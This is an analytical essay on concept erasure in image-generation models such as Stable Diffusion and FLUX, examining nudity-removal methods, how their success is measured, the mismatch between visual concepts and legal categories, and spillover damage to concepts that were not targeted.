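Researchers designed many erasure methods for the U-Net, the type of network Stable Diffusion originally used, and *FlowErase-OPD* reports that some of them do not work well on FLUX. Researchers are extending erasure to newer models. TEA works on Stable Diffusion 3.5 as well as version 1.4. Kumar and colleagues tested BLOCK on Infinity, which builds a picture at successively finer scales, and *ScaleErasure* (2026) presents a method for generators of that type. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) covers fast models that generate an image in only a few steps.

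Erasure still does not fully remove nudity from the newer models' output. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), 1,554 of 4,000 pictures from the unaltered FLUX.1-dev failed a nudity check. Adding the study's new technique to an existing erasure method lowered the average nudity score by a further 17%, but some pictures still failed.

*PEAK*, published in August 2026, compares a new method with nine others and still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 for its main nudity test. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, published that November, uses the same model for its main nudity test. Using the same model makes methods easier to compare, and researchers can edit a company's private model only if the company lets them.

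### How researchers measure success

To test whether a method has erased nudity, researchers usually run a fixed set of prompts through the model before and after the erasure and use software to count the nude pictures. The standard set is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts). Its creators searched Lexica, a website where people share generated pictures, for 26 words and phrases associated with offensive content, and collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written. Many of the prompts are fairly harmless. When Chen and colleagues ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.4, human annotators found nudity in about 16% of the pictures.

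Researchers usually count nudity with NudeNet, which detects particular body parts and gives a confidence score for each. They commonly count any detection above 0.6. Gong and colleagues broke down the 646 body parts that NudeNet found in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. There were 183 female breasts and 31 sets of genitals, but 171 bellies, 129 armpits and 42 feet made up more than half of the total. An erasure method can therefore improve its nudity score substantially by generating pictures with fewer bare bellies.

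NudeNet also makes mistakes. On the 8,015 pictures that Chen and colleagues had people label, it agreed with them about nudity about 82% of the time. Only 16% of the pictures showed nudity, so a program that never reported any would have agreed 84% of the time. Chen and colleagues preferred a model that answers questions about pictures. They asked it "Does this figure show nudity?", or the same question about another concept, and counted the picture as showing the concept if the probability of a yes was above one half. They noticed that software and people tended to disagree about abstract or artistic pictures.

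From these counts, researchers calculate the erasure proportion:

(N₀ − N) / N₀

N₀ is the number of offending pictures from the original model, and N is the number from the altered one. In ESD's original test, the reduction is (796 − 134) / 796, or 83%. The figure depends heavily on how researchers run the test. The UCE team measured a 64% reduction for the same version of ESD. Chen and colleagues measured 72% on I2P when they erased only the word "nudity". When they gave ESD a list of 14 words covering nudity, violence and horror, it removed only 6% of the offending pictures. They attribute this to settings that need adjusting for each concept.

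Researchers also check that the altered model still draws other things well. They usually take prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, and calculate some of these scores:

- FID compares the statistical features of two large sets of pictures, such as generated pictures and real photographs. Lower is better.
- LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, for example before and after erasure. Lower means that the model has changed less.
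- The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. Higher is better.

COCO contains no nudity, so these scores don't measure whether a model can still generate nudes that someone has good reason to want. Erasing nudity can even improve the scores. In the original ESD test, the altered model had a better FID than the unaltered one (13.68 against 14.50), and Gandikota and colleagues suggested that this was because COCO has no nudes.

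If an altered model can still draw the picture for the cancer leaflet, NudeNet counts an exposed breast, which lowers the method's score. A model that can no longer draw it gets a higher erasure score and the same quality scores, so a method that blocked every medical picture of a breast could rank first.

Newer measures make finer distinctions, but none closes this gap. Chen and colleagues propose a score that rewards a method for removing sexual body parts more thoroughly than feet, armpits and bellies. It groups breasts with genitals, so losing the leaflet still counts as a success. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) introduces a test of whether a model can still generate related concepts, such as cameras after guns are erased. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* counts the pictures in which no recognisable person remains, because a blur avoids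 nudity but is an unhelpful response to "nude woman".

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, compared what 19 earlier papers had measured. Their table has columns for erasing the target, retaining other concepts, speed, computing cost, image quality, and bias by gender and ethnicity, but none for a picture's purpose or value. Their own benchmark covers 206 concepts with 13 measures, from which they concluded that current methods often remove concepts only superficially. To test what survives the erasure of nudity and other offensive content, they used everyday objects and similar-looking concepts that they considered neutral and safe, and did not include lawful nudes among the things a model should keep.

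Human judges could consider a picture's purpose if researchers told them what it was. The ten people who rated pictures for *ScaleErasure* scored how well each method removed the unwanted concept, how well it preserved the rest of the picture, and how natural the result looked. Nobody told them why someone might have wanted the original picture.

Farashah and colleagues define the goal of erasure mathematically, in a way that leaves out the user's purpose. Their function φ(y) equals 1 if the picture y shows the concept and 0 if it does not. A successful erasure makes the average of φ small on prompts that used to produce the concept and leaves the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts unchanged. Because φ depends only on y, a picture adds the same amount to the average whether a medical illustrator or a harasser receives it.

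## Can a visual concept stand for a legal category?

Measuring success by the picture alone would be adequate if legality also depended only on the picture, and researchers sometimes write as though it does. For example, *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026), which presents a way to erase many concepts at once, suggests that erasing sexual content or celebrities' faces "helps ensure that generated content adheres to ethical and legal standards".

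"Helps" is fair, since a generator that can't draw nudity will produce fewer unlawful nudes. It will also produce fewer lawful ones, and part of that loss would remain even if engineers perfected the method. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether an image is lawful often depends on facts outside the image.
2. An engineer who erases a concept acts before those facts exist, or before the model could receive them.
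3. Therefore even a flawless erasure, which removes the whole target set and damages nothing else, must remove some lawful images or leave some unlawful ones.

### One picture with two legal answers

The law can treat the same picture differently depending on facts outside it. In England, a lecturer can legally keep a violent clip from a classified film for her class, while a man who saved the same clip for his pornography collection may be committing a crime. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues note that generating a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeping it private is unlikely to lead to copyright liability, but publishing it might. Software that is given only the picture has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will get one of them wrong.

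The strength of this argument depends on the concept being erased. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to ask a generator for a photorealistic picture of a young child in a sexual act, even if American law doesn't prohibit such a picture when the child is fictional and the picture isn't obscene. That visual concept nearly matches what the law forbids, so the argument against erasing it is weak. The argument is much stronger against erasing nudity, which the law usually permits.

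Philosophers have a similar dispute about moral reasons. Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it in another. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, quotes his claim that any consideration can have its "practical polarity reversed by changes in context", and gives the example of pleasure, which is often good but is bad when it comes from watching someone else's pain. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, replies that some reasons never seem to reverse, and that an animal's suffering, for example, always counts against the act that causes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), other critics say that Dancy mistakes part of a reason for the whole, which includes the context. The encyclopedia adds that even if holism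 is true, principles could still describe how context matters. The case against erasure does not depend on Dancy being right, because legislators have already written laws in which nudity counts differently in different settings. If his critics are right, the whole reason against the office fake is something like "a realistic nude of an identifiable woman, published against her will". That may count against publication every time, but a viewer can't see all of it in the picture.

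### What the engineer cannot know

Some of the relevant facts, such as the caption, the audience and the advertising, do not exist when an engineer edits the weights, because nobody has chosen them yet. Other facts exist but the engineer has no access to them, such as a colleague's refusal or the date of birth of a real person whose photograph someone will upload next year. Better information could in principle reveal the colleague's refusal, but not an audience that the user has yet to choose.

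An engineer who erases a concept could take some account of what users type, for example by training the model to respond to "a nude for a cancer leaflet" and not to "a nude of my colleague". But a prompt may describe the facts incompletely or falsely, and the engineer has still decided in advance how the model will respond to it.

For any given prompt, erasing a concept divides the possible pictures into those the model can still make and those it can't. A picture that is lawful for one person to use and unlawful for another has to fall into one of these groups. If the model can't make it, the cancer charity can't generate it for its leaflet, but if the model can, the harasser can generate it too. A more precise method brings the division closer to what the engineer intended, but that doesn't help when the same picture should be allowed for one user and blocked for another.

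Actual methods do worse than this. They damage concepts outside the target set, and *Beyond Text Prompts* reports that differently worded prompts can bring an erased concept back. Still, it is unsurprising that a technical measure fits the law imperfectly, and police and judges make mistakes too. Comparing erasure with the alternatives requires knowing how many mistakes it must make and how much they matter.

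### The smallest possible number of mistakes

Take a group of requests that the system cannot tell apart, and let p be the share that would lead to an unlawful image or use. The system can allow them all or block them all. If it allows them, it makes a mistake on the share p. If it blocks them, it makes a mistake on the rest, 1 − p. Any single rule therefore has an error rate of at least

min(p, 1 − p)

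which means whichever of the two numbers is smaller. If 30 of 1,000 requests are unlawful, allowing everything leads to 30 mistakes and blocking everything leads to 970. No rule for that group can do better than 30.

Blocking requests at random doesn't help either. If the system blocks a random fraction q of them, its expected error rate is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. This is a weighted average of the two earlier rates, so it can't be lower than the smaller of them.

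A larger network or a better erasure method can't lower this minimum error rate, because the system never receives the missing information. The rate is highest, at one half, when lawful and unlawful requests are equally common. It falls to zero when the requests are all lawful or all unlawful.

p also depends on who is asking. For nudity requests, it would presumably be very low on a hospital's internal system and very high on a website that advertises fake nudes of real people. A developer who publishes a model's weights has to choose one setting for both.

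### When blocking everything does less harm

Counting mistakes treats a missing leaflet and a humiliating fake as equally bad, which few people would accept. Suppose instead that each unlawful image does harm H and each lawful image has value V. Across N requests, allowing everything costs pHN and blocking everything costs (1 − p)VN. Blocking is better when

pH > (1 − p)V, or equivalently p > V/(V + H)

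If H equals V, the threshold is one half, so a developer should block only if most of the requests are unlawful. If 30 of 1,000 requests are unlawful, allowing all 1,000 causes a loss of 30V and blocking them all causes a loss of 970V, so blocking would be a serious overreaction.

If H is 99 times V, the threshold falls to one in a hundred. Allowing the same 1,000 requests now does 2,970V of harm, while blocking them still loses 970V of value. Blocking is now much better, even though 97% of the pictures it prevents are lawful. The fact that most of what erasure removes is lawful is therefore not enough alone to justify rejecting it.

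The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to V, so a blanket rule can be justified either because the harm is grave or because the lawful pictures are worth very little. Few people would miss a lawful but pointless picture, so even a moderate harm might outweigh the loss of many of them. A medical illustration is worth much more, though its value is still limited.

Both H and V need correcting before anyone uses these numbers. H should include only the harm that blocking prevents. If half of the harassers would switch to another generator, an H of 99V falls to 49.5V and the threshold roughly doubles, to about 2%. Likewise, V should include only what lawful users lose. A charity that can hire a photographer loses some money and time but may still produce its leaflet.

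Adding these quantities together also raises a moral problem, because they fall on different people. The woman in the office fake gets nothing from someone else's leaflet. A person who thinks nobody should suffer that humiliation for the convenience of others can set H so high that blocking comes out ahead at almost any value of p, but then the assumption about H determines the result and the arithmetic adds little.

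American constitutional law also limits a government's freedom to make this trade. Justice White's reasoning in *Ferber* came close to the formula, but Justice Kennedy's reasoning in 2002 did not.

### Five mismatches between unlearning and policy

Bogen and colleagues approach the same problem from the technical side. They examine machine unlearning in general, which includes concept erasure, and describe five mismatches between the methods and what policymakers hope to achieve with them:

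1. Suppressing outputs does not replace removing training data. If a law requires a developer to delete someone's photographs from the training set, making the model less likely to draw that person would probably not be enough.
2. Removing training data does not reliably suppress outputs. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man and miss the photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form would work better, but would ruin the model.
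3. A model is not the same as its outputs. A model trained without a woman's records might still reveal something about her health if a user types in details about her and the model has learned from similar people.
4. Outputs are not the same as what people do with them. An innocuous output can serve a harmful purpose, and no method that works inside the model can control that.
5. Unlearning has side effects on information that nobody meant to target, and developers can't always predict them.

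The gap between an output and its use is the most important of these for the law. The paper illustrates it with a model that suggests molecules for new drugs. Whether a molecule does good or harm also depends on what the user knows and on laboratory tests that the model can't perform. Similarly, a harasser might use an image generator to make a nude of nobody in particular, then add a colleague's face in another program. The generator's output would be lawful in most places.

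Copyright is a close parallel. American law permits some copying as "fair use", which depends on the facts of each case, including the purpose of the new work and its effect on the market for the original. Courts are less tolerant of a copy that replaces the original, as a free PDF of a textbook may when students download it instead of buying the book.

None of the methods Bogen and colleagues describe can distinguish a fair use from an infringing copy, which they point out is hard for courts too. Removing an image from the training data may prevent fair uses of it along with infringing ones. Targeting only exact copies is not enough, because a new drawing can also infringe copyright. A developer might have to erase other cartoon mice to prevent every cartoon that looks too much like Mickey Mouse.

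The logic is the same in both cases, but the stakes are less alike. Money can usually compensate a studio for a lost sale, but it can't make a woman's colleagues forget a fake nude of her that they have seen. H is therefore likely to be far larger relative to V for intimate images, so one could consistently oppose erasing Mickey Mouse and support erasing some kinds of sexual image.

Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". They cite the computer scientist Ed Felten, who called a similar hope for computers the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". They note that a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it can do little besides make toast. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who similarly say that building a model nobody can misuse is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for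 bad things".

That comparison is a little too strong as an objection to all erasure. A developer may only want to make one kind of misuse harder, and a generator that can't draw a particular atrocity can still draw almost everything else. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees with many of their points but argues that changing the model is sometimes the right safety measure. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes one reason to do so, which is that some outputs are harmful in themselves and developers can deal with them most efficiently while building the model. But it also finds many criticisms of this approach compelling, including that constraints on models can hinder useful applications while preventing little harm. If an output is harmful in itself, p is close to 1, so the two sides may disagree more about how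 many concepts qualify than about the principle.

Bogen and colleagues do not dismiss suppression altogether, because they expect judges and regulators will sometimes ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, without demanding perfect results. There is a precedent in privacy law. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google should keep certain information about people out of its search results in EU countries, without necessarily deleting it from storage. When a law requires only reasonable efforts to suppress something, erasure could be part of a developer's compliance, though erasing a concept would not show whether a particular picture was lawful.

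### The case for crude rules

Many legal rules ignore relevant facts. A country may set the minimum driving age at 16 to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but this excludes some careful 15-year-olds and allows some reckless 17-year-olds to drive. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even when it does not serve its purpose. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, allows a bear.

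Schauer defends such rules because officials who may depart from a rule whenever they think its result is silly will sometimes misjudge what is silly, so that approach leads to mistakes too. He thinks it is not immoral to prefer a procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand to one that produces ten, even if someone can point to a particular injustice among the six. By the same reasoning, a critic of erasure has to show that some other arrangement would do better overall, and the loss of one cancer leaflet is not enough to show that.

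This is a good argument, and it rules out a lazy objection to erasure. But it requires comparing the mistakes, and in the example above blocking makes 970 in a thousand cases. Blanket erasure of nudity is unlikely to make fewer mistakes, so it could be the better choice only if its mistakes were much less serious than those it prevents. Schauer allows for this, since he weighs wrong results by multiplying their frequency by their harm.

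Erasure leaves no room for exceptions, which further weakens its analogy with legal rules. On Schauer's account, American law treats most rules as strong presumptions. A judge normally follows the rule but can set it aside for an unusually powerful reason, and may need only a quick look at the case to notice one. The restaurant's manager can do the same when the guide dog arrives. When a hospital asks an erased model for an anatomical picture, nobody checks whether the request deserves an exception, and the model could not produce the picture even if somebody did.

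Schauer also values rules because they settle who gets to decide. A police officer may be right that an unauthorised wiretap would do more good than harm in a particular case, but many people would still not want the officer to have the power to revise the rule. This reasoning does little to support a developer who cites the law as a reason to erase nudity, because legislators considered medical and educational images and chose to exempt many of them. A private company is usually free to adopt a different rule, as this developer has, but it is then not applying the legislature's decision.

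The economic case for rules is stronger. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content courts settle afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to apply. It is also cheaper for people to find out what a rule requires, so they are more likely to follow it.

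In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, Posner (1997) sets out the simplest version of Kaplow's model. A legislature compares the one-time cost of making a rule with the expected total cost of judging each case under a standard. If a rule costs $1 million to prepare and a court spends $10,000 on each case, the rule is cheaper once there are more than 100 cases.

An image generator passes that point almost immediately. People make 4 billion images with OpenAI's tools every week, and if human reviewers spent ten cents' worth of time on each one, review would cost $400 million a week. Opponents of erasure should concede that most decisions about generated images will have to follow rules set in advance.

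They need not concede that those rules must be about appearance. Kaplow separates the question of when a law's content is decided from how simple or detailed the law is, and a rule can be detailed without waiting for a court. Britain's exclusion for classified films depends on a certificate, and a hosted service could likewise have a rule that depends on the kind of account. Concept erasure has the low running costs of a rule, but it is a particularly simple one that can't refer to a certificate or an account. The number of images justifies automatic decisions but doesn't settle what information the software should use.

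Posner also raises an objection that applies to both the cost threshold and Kaplow's model. Before choosing between a rule and a standard, a legislature would need to estimate the cost of the rule, the cost of enforcement, the probability of an accident and several other quantities. It could commission studies, but deciding whether they were worth their cost might require another study. Posner accepts that models can usefully show which variables matter even when nobody can measure them precisely, but he suspects that this defence fails for the choice between rules and standards.

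The values of p, V and H are just as hard to measure. The usual nudity counts don't measure p, and humiliation has no market price. The threshold is most useful when large errors in the estimates wouldn't change the decision. If an image does 10,000 times more harm than its lawful counterpart does good, it hardly matters whether 2% or 20% of the requests are unlawful. It also doesn't matter if H and V are roughly equal, because the threshold is then about one half and both percentages are far below it. For a concept with intermediate harm, the decision may depend on a value that nobody knows.

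### What a prompt can add

The error floor applies only to requests that the system can't tell apart, and users' prompts contain some information about their purposes. If that information separates safer requests from riskier ones, the system can use a different rule for each group.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests for nudity are unlawful. In 100 of the requests, the user names or uploads a photograph of a private person, and 80 of these are unlawful. Only 20 of the other 900 are unlawful. The table shows the lowest possible loss with one rule for all requests and with a separate rule for each group.

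| Harm of an unlawful image | Best single rule | Cost of single rule | Best pair of rules | Cost of pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = V | Allow all | 100V | Block only requests about a private person | 40V |
| H = 9V | Either | 900V | Block only requests about a private person | 200V |
| H = 99V | Block all | 900V | Block both groups | 900V |

Context helps most in the middle row, where it cuts the cost by more than three quarters. It makes no difference in the bottom row, because more than 1% of requests are unlawful even in the safer group, so the system should block that group too. Context is worth using only if it is good enough to change the decision.

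Harassers can also lie about their purposes, and they will learn to type "for a medical textbook" if that gets them the picture. Suppose 300 honest users give a medical reason. If H equals V, the system should accept that reason as long as no more than 300 liars also give it. The limit falls to 33 liars if H is 9V and to three if H is 99V.

A generator can't check a person's stated purpose against what they do later, as a court can. So for the most serious categories, a developer is right to give an unsupported statement of purpose almost no weight. Erasure has an advantage here because it makes no exceptions that someone could get by lying.

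This advantage is smaller where harm is moderate, and some information is harder to fake than a medical purpose. A harasser who wants a nude of a particular colleague has to give the generator her face, unless he adds it afterwards with another program. Hiding evidence of a bad purpose takes more work than inventing a good one, so a system that responds to signs of harm will be harder to fool than one that accepts good excuses.

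### Harm that courts reach too late

A court may take a year to convict someone who made a fake nude, but everyone in the victim's office can see the image within hours. Some harassers are anonymous, and others don't expect to be prosecuted. At 4 billion images a week, even one unlawful image in a million would mean 4,000 a week, and few court systems could hear that many extra cases. If the law can't act in time, blocking such images in the generator may be the only protection a victim gets.

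This argument is persuasive when the harm is grave and irreversible. A charity wrongly denied a picture can often get a substitute later, but nobody can reliably recall a fake once people have copied it. H and V should reflect that difference, which favours blocking.

Scale alone does not favour blocking, however. With ten times as many requests, allowing them produces ten times as many fakes, and blocking them loses ten times as many lawful images. Both sides of the inequality grow by the same factor, so the threshold doesn't change. Scale does change the cost of examining each case, which is again Kaplow's argument for a rule.

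Laws that apply after a fake is made can also lower p and H. If the prospect of two years in prison deters some people from publishing fakes, p falls. If a platform removes a fake within 48 hours of a valid request, as American law now requires, the picture has less time to spread and H falls. Blanket erasure is therefore easiest to justify where enforcement is weak, and a developer who erased a concept for that reason would have grounds to reconsider if enforcement improved. The developer of a hosted model can restore the concept in the next version, but users who downloaded open weights keep the erased version unless they replace or alter it.

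## Damage to concepts that were not meant to be erased

Erasure can damage concepts outside its target set. Researchers have measured this spillover in detail for everyday objects but much less thoroughly for human bodies.

### Cars, couches and birds

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods on 79 kinds of object from the COCO photographs, sorted into 11 broader groups such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt named an object, with or without one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. This gave 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all. They generated four pictures per prompt, or 20,224 for each model.

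The target set for erasing "car" also included red cars, small cars and every other variant, while the preserve set included everything else. Four image-recognition programs checked whether each picture contained what its prompt described. The table gives the range of their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Model | Erased concepts still recognisable | Preserved concepts still recognisable |
|---|---|---|
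| Unaltered | 92–93% | 92% |
| UCE | 29–30% | 65–68% |
| RECE | 23–24% | 58–60% |
| MACE | 26–29% | 55–58% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25% | 55–57% |
| ESD | 31–34% | 53–56% |
| SPM | 32–35% | 53–55% |

RECE is the method of Gong and colleagues, AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder to resist prompts designed to defeat the erasure, and SPM adds small trainable modules. Even UCE, which preserved the most, failed on about a third of the pictures that the erasure should not have affected, compared with about a twelfth for the unaltered model. SPM did poorly at both erasure and preservation, so spillover does not result only from thorough erasure.

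Erasure did the most damage to the concepts most similar to the target. After "blue couch" was erased with any of the six methods, the model could no longer draw a blue chair, and erasing "red car" damaged images of red buses. This is probably because the model uses many of the same weights for similar concepts. A blue chair and a blue couch are both blue and both furniture, so a change that suppresses one tends to suppress the other. The two-dimensional example of UCE showed the same effect with an anatomical drawing.

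Erasure was weaker for prompts further from the erased term. Models that no longer drew "a bird" still drew "a red bird". In models with "vehicle" erased, one recognition program still found vehicles in 92% to 95% of the pictures made from prompts for specific kinds, such as cars. An erased model can therefore still draw the target for a determined user who rewords the request, while failing an honest user who wants something similar.

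Saha and colleagues also measured attribute leakage, in which a property from the prompt attaches to the wrong object. Their prompts paired an erased object that had an attribute with a preserved object that had none. The preserved object took on the attribute in about 35% of pictures from the unaltered model and in 52% to 62% after erasure. For example, given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, a model that could no longer draw a bench drew a wooden bird. Maps of the model's attention layers showed that the influence of "wooden" had moved from the bench to the bird.

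Saha and colleagues left out COCO's "person" category, so their study includes no people and applies to bodies only by analogy. The analogy suggests that erasing nudity would damage pictures of swimmers or surgical patients more than pictures of bicycles, but it doesn't indicate how much more.

### Similar animals and similar painters

Other tests have found less damage with some of the same methods. For *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of over 100 concepts, each paired with others that a model might confuse with it. For example, they erased "cat" and asked for tigers, or erased "goldfish" and asked for guppies. For objects that looked similar to the erased one, the share of recognisable pictures fell from 85% to between 64% and 66% with four of the five methods, but only to 83% with UCE.

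UCE lost two percentage points in this test and about 25 in the test by Saha and colleagues. The prompts may explain some of the difference, since a prompt for a small red wooden car includes more details that a model can get wrong than a prompt for a tiger. UCE also erased less than the other methods in this test, and a program still recognised the target in 42% of its pictures. A developer should therefore not rely on a single spillover figure for any method.

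Erasure did more unintended damage to painters' styles than to objects. Erasing one artist reduced the share of pictures that a program matched to a similar artist from 69% to 61% with UCE and to 23% with Receler. Erasing Edgar Degas visibly changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt, another Impressionist, so an art teacher could lose access to Cassatt's style when a developer erases Degas.

Automatic scores can miss damage that people notice. Eleven colleagues of the researchers each compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that should have survived erasure. One picture in each pair came from the unaltered model and the other from a model that had undergone concept erasure. The colleagues generally preferred the unaltered model's pictures for quality and saw fewer distortions in them, even when the erasure was done with UCE.

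### Women, bellies and feet

The most direct evidence of how erasure affects pictures of people comes from Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*. They erased "nudity" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated 200 pictures for each of a range of other words, and measured how much the match between pictures and words had worsened. It worsened considerably for "women", "men", "person" and "naked", but hardly changed for "bamboo" and "garbage truck". When they erased "garbage truck" instead, the match worsened for boats, cars and buses but not for women.

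The change in score is evidence that erasing nudity affects ordinary requests for people. It doesn't show what went wrong in the pictures, because the score measures only how well a picture matches a word. Some of the change may be harmless. If the unaltered model tended to show women with bare skin unprompted, a model that stopped doing so could also score differently.

Counts of body parts give a more detailed picture but are harder to interpret. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) includes these counts from the detector NudeNet, before and after erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4:

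| Exposed body part | Unaltered | ESD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 283 | 24 | 27 |
| Bellies | 172 | 23 | 14 |
| Armpits | 169 | 29 | 29 |
| Feet | 81 | 20 | 17 |
| Male chests | 41 | 10 | 2 |

MACE removed 92% of the bellies and 90% of the female breasts. Not every missing belly is spillover, because a method that puts clothes on a nude figure also covers the belly. A better test would use prompts for pictures in which a belly or foot should be bare, such as an ultrasound examination or a podiatry leaflet.

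Chen and colleagues used similar counts to compare 13 methods of suppressing nudity. They scored each method by subtracting the percentage reduction in feet, armpits and bellies from the percentage reduction in breasts, genitals and buttocks, so a precise method should have a high score. The best score was only 12 percentage points. ESD-u, the version of ESD recommended for nudity, scored −0.3, so it removed the less sexual parts about as thoroughly as the more sexual ones. A method called SalUn scored −6.4, so it removed the less sexual parts more thoroughly. SalUn uses nude pictures to find which weights to change, and Chen and colleagues think this led the model to associate the whole human body with nudity.

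Erasing nudity sometimes removes the person as well. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance*, a November 2026 paper, reports results for 79 prompts designed to get nudity past safeguards. After erasure with RECE, 45.6% of the pictures had no recognisable person, compared with 3.8% from the unaltered model. On another set of 151 prompts, the figure rose from 0.7% to 28.5%. With ESD, the figures for the two sets were 7.6% and 4.0%. RECE produced no fully explicit pictures on the first set, partly because it often failed to draw anyone. Every prompt sought nudity, so these results show what a user gets in place of a nude and are weak evidence about pictures of clothed people.

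Erasing other concepts could especially damage a model's ability to draw rare medical subjects. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), the model got worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes (small turrets for church bells) whichever concept the researchers erased. Even before any erasure, it drew them recognisably only about 60% of the time. An uncommon skin condition might be affected in the same way, though the experiment did not include one.

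### Statues and paintings

The evidence on classical art is thinner. Amara and colleagues paired "nudity" with the Venus de Milo, an ancient statue with bare breasts, as something a model should still be able to draw. But they combined the result with those for three other pairs, including guns and weapons, and with scores for how well each method had erased its targets, so readers can't tell whether the models could still draw the statue.

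Other researchers count such a statue as a failure of erasure. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) prints an AI evaluator's report on a picture of a white marble-like nude. The report identifies the figure as a statue but still records a violation of the policy on nudity. Losing the statue would therefore count as a success by this standard, but as spillover under the first approach. American obscenity law is closer to the first approach, since nudity alone cannot make a statue obscene.

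NudeNet can also flag people who are not nude. In *VisualErase*, it flagged 36 of 118 pictures in which a stricter check found no recognisable explicit anatomy. Covered people, male torsos and armour could trigger it. An engineer who chooses the erasure method with the lowest NudeNet count may therefore favour one that also suppresses harmless images, such as those of knights in armour.

### Ordinary prompts

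To test how erasure affects harmless requests, Chen and colleagues erased nudity, violence and horror together, then generated pictures from 10,000 COCO captions. The table shows five of the 13 methods they tested. SLD applies guidance during generation, and its adjustable strength makes the trade-off easy to see. Lower FID and higher CLIP scores are better.

| Method | Offending pictures removed | FID on ordinary captions | CLIP score |
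|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 5% | 17.8 | 24.7 |
| SLD, medium | 58% | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| SLD, maximum | 92% | 33.4 | 23.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 71% | 22.2 | 23.2 |
| MACE | 34% | 51.2 | 16.4 |

Raising SLD from medium to maximum strength removed far more offending pictures but made ordinary ones worse. ESD-u had the best FID of all 13 methods, but that means little because it removed only 5% of its targets. MACE did badly on ordinary captions without erasing much, so some of the damage comes from poor methods or settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

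The comparison has no score for the unaltered model, so it ranks the methods without showing how much each one reduced image quality. COCO also mixes images of people with images of kitchens, buses and giraffes, so a method could ruin pictures of women and still get a respectable average score.

### Filtering in Stable Diffusion 2 and 3

Filtering nudity out of the training data might also make a model worse at drawing anatomy, because fewer bodies would remain in the data. The usual example is Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, which many users complained drew people worse than earlier versions. Its developer, Stability AI, released version 2.1 two weeks later and said that the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training data, and that it had since loosened the filter.

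The company knew what was in its data, so its account of the missing images of people is good evidence. The claim that their absence caused the bad anatomy is plausible but harder to establish, because version 2.0 also had a new text encoder. After Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was released in June 2024, users shared pictures of women lying on grass with tangled or missing limbs. Many also blamed the filtering of nudity, but this was conjecture because they had no unfiltered version of the same model to compare.

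Published tests mostly measured how much nudity remained. On the I2P prompts, Chen and colleagues found that version 2.1 produced 12% fewer nude pictures than version 1.4. On three other sets of prompts it produced more, and the overall reduction was only 4%. On one of those three sets, it also produced about 50% more violent pictures. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) also found that version 2.1 still generated nudity. So users could have lost some quality in pictures of people without gaining much protection, but these tests did not measure how accurately the models drew anatomy.

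A proper experiment would train two models that differ only in the filter and then compare how well they draw hands, limbs and clothed bodies. A well-funded university laboratory could do this using the published recipe for i1.

### Newer methods and newer models

Developers of erasure methods can fairly reply that many of these results come from older techniques, and that spillover is falling. Bui and colleagues reduced it by repeatedly searching for the concept that the erasure was damaging most and adding a penalty for changing it. They tested this by erasing five kinds of object at once and prompting the model for five others. The unaltered model drew the others recognisably 78% of the time, compared with 23% after UCE, 44% after the method of Kumari and colleagues, and 55% after the new method. When the team erased nudity, the new method also left fewer exposed bodies in the images than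 ESD or UCE did.

This is a substantial improvement, though it still loses more than a quarter of the pictures the original model got right. It may also do too little to protect images of breasts, which a breast-cancer charity needs. Bui and colleagues found that preserving "person" while erasing "nudity" protected other concepts much better than preserving a blank prompt. But in the model's text encoder, "person" is more similar to "feet" (0.57) than to "female breast" (0.49). They suggest that this is why their method spared feet more than breasts, a result most developers would welcome.

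Protecting more neighbouring concepts can also weaken the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the preserve set, images of those animals improved, but cats began to reappear. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) offers two strengths of erasure because of a similar trade-off. The stronger version reduced the number of exposed body parts from 1,234 to 180, with an FID of 29.6. The weaker version left 224, with a better FID of 27.3.

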